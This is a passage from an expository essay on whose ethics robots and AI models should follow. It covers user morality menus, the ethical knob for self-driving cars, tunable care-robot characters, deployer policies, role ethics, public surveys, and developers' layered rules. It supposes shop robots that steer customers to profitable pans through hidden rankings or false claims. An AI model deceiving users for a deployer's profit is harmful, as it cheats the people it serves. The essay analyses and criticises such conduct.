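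Bendel, who designed the vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, has a simpler way to give users the choice. His *morality menu* lists rules of behaviour on a screen, each with a slider that switches it on or off. *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022) describes how three students built one for a chatbot called MOBO. The menu has nine rules, including whether MOBO gives compliments, answers with prejudice or threatens the user. In 2022 Bendel and Marc Heimann adapted the idea for care robots such as Lio, and in *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* the patient moves the sliders.

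A menu is easier to check than a learned profile because the user can see every setting, but it covers only the rules that somebody thought to include. MOBO's sliders for prejudice and threats, though harmless in a student project, show that some settings shouldn't be left to the user. A man who lives alone can reasonably decide whether his robot flatters him, but he has no right to decide whether it insults his cleaner.

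*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) raises the same problem with lives at stake. It describes a self-driving car with a dial that the passenger sets before the journey. At one end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and at the other it always protects them. In the middle, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. The knob returns the choice to someone whose own life is in danger, partly for a legal reason. The law may excuse a driver who saves his own life at someone else's expense, but it is much less likely to excuse a programmer who decided in advance which strangers should die.

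Real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with continuous settings. The car multiplies the weight of each life by the chance of losing it and picks the action with the lower result. In this example, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course endangers a pedestrian:

| Weights (passenger, pedestrian) | Pedestrian's risk if the car stays on course | Swerving | Staying on course | What the car does |
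|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 90% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 70% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Stays on course |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 70% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerves |

If a passenger sets her car to value her life one and a half times as much as a stranger's, it will accept a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian to avoid a 50% chance of killing her. Contissa and colleagues expect that selfish passengers would pay more for insurance, which would help to compensate the pedestrian's family but would not give him a say in the setting.

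The main objection to following the user's ethics is that few of a robot's actions affect only one person. Misselhorn accepts this limit and applies her argument only to decisions in which other people's claims are secondary. She also applies it only to users who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, which excludes many people with dementia.

If the shop robot followed the customer's values, it would recommend the cheaper pan, since hardly anyone would set a slider to "spend my money for the shop's benefit". But the robot has only a few minutes with a stranger, too little time to learn her values, so it would have to ask what she cares about. And if she asked for a receipt with a false price to show her employer, following her values would mean helping with the deception.

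### Care robots with adjustable characters

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, adjust a robot's character instead of its individual rules. Virtue ethics judges people by their character more than by rules or outcomes, and holds that people learn to be good by observing good people. They simulated a robot that reminds a care-home resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose or alert a care worker.

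The robot has two rules, to obey the resident and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It also stores cases judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care, who serves as the virtuous example. It may break a rule only if similar cases support doing so and the result fits its character. Three numbers define that character by setting how much weight the robot gives to the resident's autonomy and to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will take.

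Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters for a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. They used six cases, which varied in how important the medicine was and whether she had already missed two doses. With insulin, or with blood-pressure medicine after two missed doses, all four versions of the robot alerted the care worker at the same point. The versions differed when less was at stake. For a painkiller with no earlier missed doses, a cautious version that valued autonomy kept reminding the patient. A bolder one eventually just recorded the missed dose, and one that put wellbeing first called the care worker after the patient had twice acknowledged a reminder but not followed it.

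Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). These are the averages over the six cases:

| Character | First ethicist | Second ethicist |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy first, cautious | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Autonomy first, willing to take risks | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Moderate on all three | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Wellbeing first, willing to take risks | 4.3 | 4.2 |

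The ethicists gave identical scores in 12 of the 24 comparisons. Their only score below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept pestering the resident about a painkiller.

A care home can't use these ratings to choose a robot's character, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account. A robot could therefore score well for faithfully following a bad setting. For example, when a patient had missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, all four robots did the same thing, but the second ethicist gave the wellbeing robot a 5 and the two robots that put autonomy first a 3, because those two should have respected the patient's autonomy more, even against the practitioner's opinion.

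Who adjusts the robot matters as much as what they can adjust. Bendel lets the patient set the sliders, whereas Ramanayake and Nallur describe care facilities choosing a robot character that suits the facility. A care home short of staff at night might prefer a robot that rarely alerts anyone, and justify that choice as respect for residents' autonomy.

### The deployer's policy

The home can reply that it is accountable for the robot. A firm can hardly take responsibility for a machine that adopts the ethics of whoever walks in, and staff couldn't predict what it would do. Deployers also know their own settings, and some differences between them are legitimate. A hospice may want its robot to bring wine to anyone who asks, while an alcohol clinic won't.

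People sometimes appeal to ownership as well. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) points out that a patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought the robot. In an earlier poll about self-driving cars, some people defended cars that save their passengers on these grounds: "I bought the car. It should protect me." Paying for a robot is a good reason for it to do the buyer's chores but a poor reason for it to wrong somebody else. For example, a daughter who buys a robot for her mother does not gain the right to read her mother's letters.

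Following the deployer's policy is a problem because the deployer often gains when the robot gives the wrong answer. Suppose a shop's robot uses the ethical knob to weigh the shop's interests against a customer's. The more expensive of two pans earns the shop an extra £15 and costs the customer an extra £40 for no benefit. If both interests have a weight of 0.5, her loss counts for 20 and the shop's gain for 7.5, so the robot recommends the cheaper pan. If the shop gives its own interest a weight of 0.8 and hers 0.2, its gain counts for 12 and her loss for 8, so the robot recommends the expensive one. The advice changes once the shop's weight passes about 0.73. The customer can't see how the knob is set, and the shop has no reason to show her.

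If ethical conduct means following the deployer's policy, a shop's robot should recommend whichever pan the shop prefers. The shop could then never find that its own policy was wrong, so the policy is useless as a test of ethical conduct. The deployer can influence what the robot does, but some other standard has to limit that influence.

### The ethics of the role

The duties of a role can limit what both the deployer and the user can ask for. A pharmacist who works for a chain should refuse to sell a dangerous combination of drugs, regardless of the chain's sales targets or how much the customer wants it. A shop assistant owes customers less. She may praise her employer's goods and needn't mention that the shop across the road is cheaper, but she shouldn't tell a customer that a pan suits him when it doesn't. Designers can build on these duties, which generations of customers, employers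 and courts have worked out in some detail.

Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, base this approach on Confucian ethics, which holds that people become good by living well in their relationships, such as those between parent and child or between friends. They choose it partly because they think Western theories put too much weight on individual liberty and too little on care for others. Since a robot can't be anyone's parent, they propose five relationships for robots: owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, teammates, and friends.

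Designers can use these relationships in a robot's reasoning, in what it says, or as a test of its behaviour. A robot asked to fetch someone else's wallet could refuse because stealing is wrong, or because the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and a good friend wouldn't take it. The behavioural test is whether the robot encourages people to reflect and become better, however its software works. Williams and colleagues suggest three principles from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu as guidelines for this: a robot should give priority to fulfilling its assigned role, avoid what people would most dislike when it has other options, and help people improve morally while refusing to assist with immoral projects.

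Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, turned the idea into software. Each rule combines a context and a relationship, and labels an action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For instance:

student is taking an exam + robot is the student's teacher → giving answers is forbidden

When someone makes a request, the program looks for rules that forbid the action in the current situation. It then uses those rules to explain its refusal, for example by saying that it can't give the answer because "a good teacher should not give their student answers". A shop could write a similar rule to stop a robot from recommending a product that doesn't suit the customer it is advising. Somebody would have to write that rule, and the program would still need some way to determine that a product doesn't suit her.

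Wen and colleagues showed 120 people videos of robots refusing requests in four settings. Some refusals mentioned the robot's role, some the context, some both and some neither. How much an explanation improved viewers' trust in the robot and their view of its intelligence depended on subtle details of how they understood the situation. *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) suggests that talking about roles may work better if people can first reflect on ethical principles.

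A role can also preserve a hierarchy that has little to do with ethics. In one of the videos, someone asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash. The robot refuses because Riley is its supervisor, and a good subordinate doesn't give its supervisor commands. Williams and Yifei Zhu (2026) acknowledge that Confucian ethics has this problem on a larger scale. They describe its origins as strictly patriarchal and look to feminist ethics for a remedy.

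The roles may also be too vague. Williams and colleagues suggest that a service robot in a public place may need to treat every customer as its supervisor. But the shop's manager is its supervisor too, and the manager and the customer may want it to sell different pans. Confucian writers recognise a duty to object when a superior is about to do wrong, so a good subordinate needn't always obey the manager. But to know when to object, the robot needs the duties of a shop assistant as well as those of a subordinate. Liu's first principle has the same problem, because a retailer could assign its robot the role of selling as many expensive pans as possible.

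Human roles may also not suit machines at all. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults how each side should behave in seven relationships, including teacher and student, customer and seller, and close friends. Some read about two humans, others about a human and a superintelligent AI ten years from now. No relationship with an AI completely matched its human equivalent. In nearly all of them, people wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was a student and the AI the teacher.

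A robot pharmacist might therefore meet resistance when it refuses a sale that a human pharmacist has the authority to refuse. That resistance is a reason to have a human confirm the refusal, but it doesn't show that robot sellers owe customers less honesty than human ones, because people can reject a machine's authority and still expect it to tell the truth.

Role ethics gives the most detailed guidance on the pans. The robot should ask about the hob, recommend the cheaper pan and explain why. It needn't volunteer the shop's profit margin, since a good assistant wouldn't normally do so, but if the customer asks, it shouldn't deny that the shop earns more on the other pan.

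### The public's shared norms

Public expectations shape much of what a role involves, so a designer might ask the public directly how a robot should behave. This has democratic appeal because robots in shops and streets affect people who never chose to use them. It also produces rules that anyone can read and challenge.

Giving a robot a single set of ethics works only if the public agrees on them. Vanderelst and Willems invited Robohub's readers to take a survey about a care robot, and wrote that if most people agreed, designers might be able to build a robot with ethics that everyone could accept. If answers varied widely, users might have to tune the robot themselves.

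The answers of 223 Americans fell between these outcomes. The participants read about Annie, who refuses her medicine and will develop one of eight non-fatal conditions without it. For each condition, they said which of twelve actions by the robot were permissible. Six of the actions, such as telling her doctor, affected her privacy, and the other six, such as physically restraining her, affected her autonomy. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of participants gave the same answer.

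That was enough to suggest some rules. The robot should always ask Annie again, should never restrain her, and should record her refusal and tell a doctor or someone she trusts if the condition is severe. It shouldn't restrict her freedom when the condition is mild. But people disagreed about small intrusions on her privacy for mild conditions, and about how far the robot could restrict her when she risked severe depression or acute schizophrenia. They also disagreed about which actions were the most intrusive. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy.

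A 75% threshold also means that up to a quarter of people can object to an "agreed" rule. The method is supposed to draw on patients, families and carers, but these respondents were online workers with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. Annie might reasonably ask why these workers should decide when the robot calls her doctor.

Norms also vary between countries. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare, collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most visitors everywhere wanted the car to save the larger number of people. Many also preferred saving the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The visitors were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries exactly. Ramanayake and Nallur cite the study as evidence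 that no single behaviour suits every place, and object to imposing a majority's values on a group with a different culture.

Some of the conflict is within individuals. Contissa and colleagues summarise a 2015 survey about self-driving cars by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. People were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths, even if that meant sacrificing the passenger, but they preferred to ride in one that would protect its passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law that would require every car to minimise deaths.

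Suppose self-driving cars have ten unavoidable crashes a year, and each must kill either one passenger or three pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, thirty people die; if every car minimises deaths, ten do. Anyone who both drives and walks is safer if every car minimises deaths. But each buyer is safest if her own car protects her and all the others minimise deaths, and if everyone buys on that basis, thirty people die. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller therefore argue for one compulsory setting. Contissa and colleagues worry that many people would then refuse to use the cars and lose their safety advantages over human drivers.

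A designer who wants to follow the public therefore has to choose between what people approve of and what they would buy. The two could also conflict in shops, where many people might want other people's robots to bargain fairly but their own to get the lowest price by any means.

In the case of the pans, misleading the customer would almost certainly violate public norms. The norms for ordinary salesmanship are less clear because they depend on the setting. In a market where everyone haggles, a seller who opens well above the price they will accept deceives nobody, but a supermarket that did the same would cheat anyone who simply paid the asking price.

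### The judgment of ethicists

Ethicists spend their careers on moral distinctions. They know the standard arguments and are practised at noticing when someone applies a principle only where it suits them. The Andersons rely on this expertise in their program, which learned to balance duties from cases on which ethicists agreed.

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have the authority to bind other people. It is unclear what distinguishes an expert in ethics from a thoughtful layperson, or how many experts a designer should consult. In care, she considers it paternalistic for experts to decide what residents are owed without involving the residents. The Andersons have since tried to consider public opinion too, but she replies that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

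She gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, understands the consequences and faces complications that are not too serious. On the Andersons' scale, accepting the refusal scores 2 for autonomy and −1 each for avoiding harm and doing good. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and 1 each for the other two. Adding up the scores would favour persuasion by 1 to 0. The Andersons' program doesn't simply add them, so respect for this patient's faith depends on how much weight its ethicists give to autonomy, and those ethicists may be unlike anyone the patient has met.

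It would help to know whether ethicists' judgments differ much from other people's. The survey by Chen and colleagues, about deceiving an older adult over pills or a child over a game, can't show this because its experts applied prescribed ethical theories rather than giving their own judgments.

Its results suggest that the theories were closer to one another, and to lay opinion, than the significance tests imply. When the adult and the child had each made one mistake, the difference between the two tasks was significant for the ethics of care (p = 0.031) but not for Kantian ethics (p = 0.063). With the exact test that Chen and colleagues used for small samples, a split of six experts to none would produce the first value, and five to none the second. The apparent disagreement between the two theories could therefore be due to one expert's answer. Among laypeople, the difference fell just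 short of significance (p = 0.055).

Ethicists of almost any school would have the robot recommend the cheaper pan. They would be more likely to disagree about whether it should tell the customer the profit margin without being asked. Some would say that respecting her requires telling her anything that might change her mind, and others that she already knows shops exist to make money.

### Why averaging opinions does not settle what is right

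If users, ethicists and countries disagree, a robot programmed with the average of everyone's views could still act unethically, because the average only describes what people think, and most people can be wrong. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the late 1970s, almost all the doctors in a similar survey elsewhere preferred to tell them. A robot that followed the consensus would have hidden the diagnosis in 1961 and disclosed it less than twenty years later, though few people would say that doctors' duties to their patients had changed so completely in between.

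Averaging opinions also gives everyone equal weight, whatever they have at stake. Two hundred strangers who mildly approve of telling Annie's doctor outnumber Annie, who has to live with the robot. And many people form opinions without knowing the relevant facts. For example, they can't object to a shop ranking its pans by profit if they don't know it does so. Popularity is a particularly poor guide here because people give higher ratings to robots that agree with them.

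Majority opinion can even contradict itself. Take the woman who fell and asked her household robot not to tell her daughter. Suppose three people agree that it should tell the daughter only if the danger is serious and a serious danger justifies breaking a confidence:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would a serious danger justify telling? | Should the robot tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
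| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for telling the daughter while a majority also rejects telling her, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. The robot would tell the daughter if its designer polled people on the principles but not if the designer polled them on the case, and the votes can't determine which poll to use.

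Surveys are still useful for finding out what will surprise or offend people, and which rules are uncontroversial enough to adopt without much argument. Where people disagree, their reasons matter more than how many people hold each view. Nyholm et al. urge researchers to draw on more cultures and highlight work on Ubuntu, a southern African tradition that understands people through their relationships with others. Such work may offer arguments that no one in a European survey would have thought of.

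### The layered rules of AI developers

The companies that develop the language models inside some robots have published rules for whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar but less rigid order. It compares this business to an employer whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without asking for reasons. In its example, an airline gives its customer-service assistant the odd-seeming instruction not to discuss the weather, possibly to avoid appearing to predict delays.

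Under Anthropic's rules, the deployer can restrict what the model does and change its manner, but can't turn it against its users. Whatever the deployer says, the model should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency help if a life is in danger, and it should not deceive them in ways that harm their interests or deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. Users can adjust the model further within the deployer's limits.

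This is close to role ethics, with the duties of a decent employee written out. Its advantage over a single standard is that each party decides the matters it has some claim to decide. The shop can choose what its robot sells, and the customer can choose whether she wants a long explanation, but neither can authorise the robot to cheat the other. Older people and other participants in discussions about home care robots suggested something similar. They favoured compromise and negotiation when people disagreed over how to use a robot, and saw some value in an agreement between user and provider before the robot arrived.

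The top layer, which developers control, is the weak point because nobody elected them and they earn more from deployers than from shoppers. A developer that set its limits too strictly could lose a supermarket chain's business to a competitor. Published rules at least let outsiders see what the developer has promised, and the law can impose limits that every developer must follow.

### When the deployer pays and the user is harmed

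The layered rules deal well with crude instructions. If a manager told the robot to say that the more expensive pan was best for small hobs, the robot should refuse, because the statement is false and would cost customers money. It could comply, as a human assistant would, if the manager told it to mention the premium range first. But tests of models in robots give reason for caution about how reliably a given model would follow such rules.

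A profit-ranked list is harder to deal with. The shop's software may give the language model only a list of pans, with the most profitable at the top and nothing to show that profit set the order. The robot then tells the customer that the first pan is the best match. Nobody has instructed it to deceive her, so a rule against deceptive instructions doesn't apply. The maker could close this gap by giving the model separate figures for how well each pan suits the customer and how much the shop earns on it, and by letting profit decide only between pans that suit her equally well. An inspector could check that more easily than a general promise of honesty.

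The limits also need to be stricter when users can't leave. Telling a shopper that the robot can't discuss a topic protects her fairly well, because she can ask someone else or go to another shop. But suppose a care home instructs its robot not to discuss whether residents may refuse their evening sedative. The robot follows the published rule and says it can't help with that question. This helps very little if a resident can't get out of bed and her only other source of advice is the staff who wrote the instruction. The ethics of the role gives a better answer here, because a good carer would tell her that she may refuse, or put her in touch with someone independent who could.

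### When bystanders are affected

Rules that protect the user from the deployer may not protect anyone else. Anthropic's constitution asks its models to consider other people's interests, for instance by being honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, though the model doesn't represent them. The law also protects bystanders. But a visitor may not know that a household robot has settings, while its owner can adjust them every day.

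A workable division is to let users decide what mainly affects them and to apply shared norms to everything else. A resident could choose how often the robot checks on her, but not whether it records the woman in the next bed. Many cases will be less clear. If the resident turns off the night-time checks and then falls, her neighbour may have to call for help and a carer may lose an hour's sleep. These effects are probably too small to override her choice. A car's ethical knob has much graver effects on others, because its purpose is to set whether the passenger or somebody else is more likely to die. The case for a common rule is therefore much stronger for cars than for bedside checks.

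Bystanders are most at risk when the user and the deployer want the same thing. Suppose an old man has reserved the last cheap pan in a shop and is on his way to collect it. Another customer, who is the robot's user, offers it £10 above the price for the pan. A good shop assistant would tell her that the pan is taken. But she wants the pan and the shop would earn more, so both the user's values and a policy of maximising profit favour the sale. Protecting the user from the deployer doesn't help the old man, because nobody is trying to harm the user.
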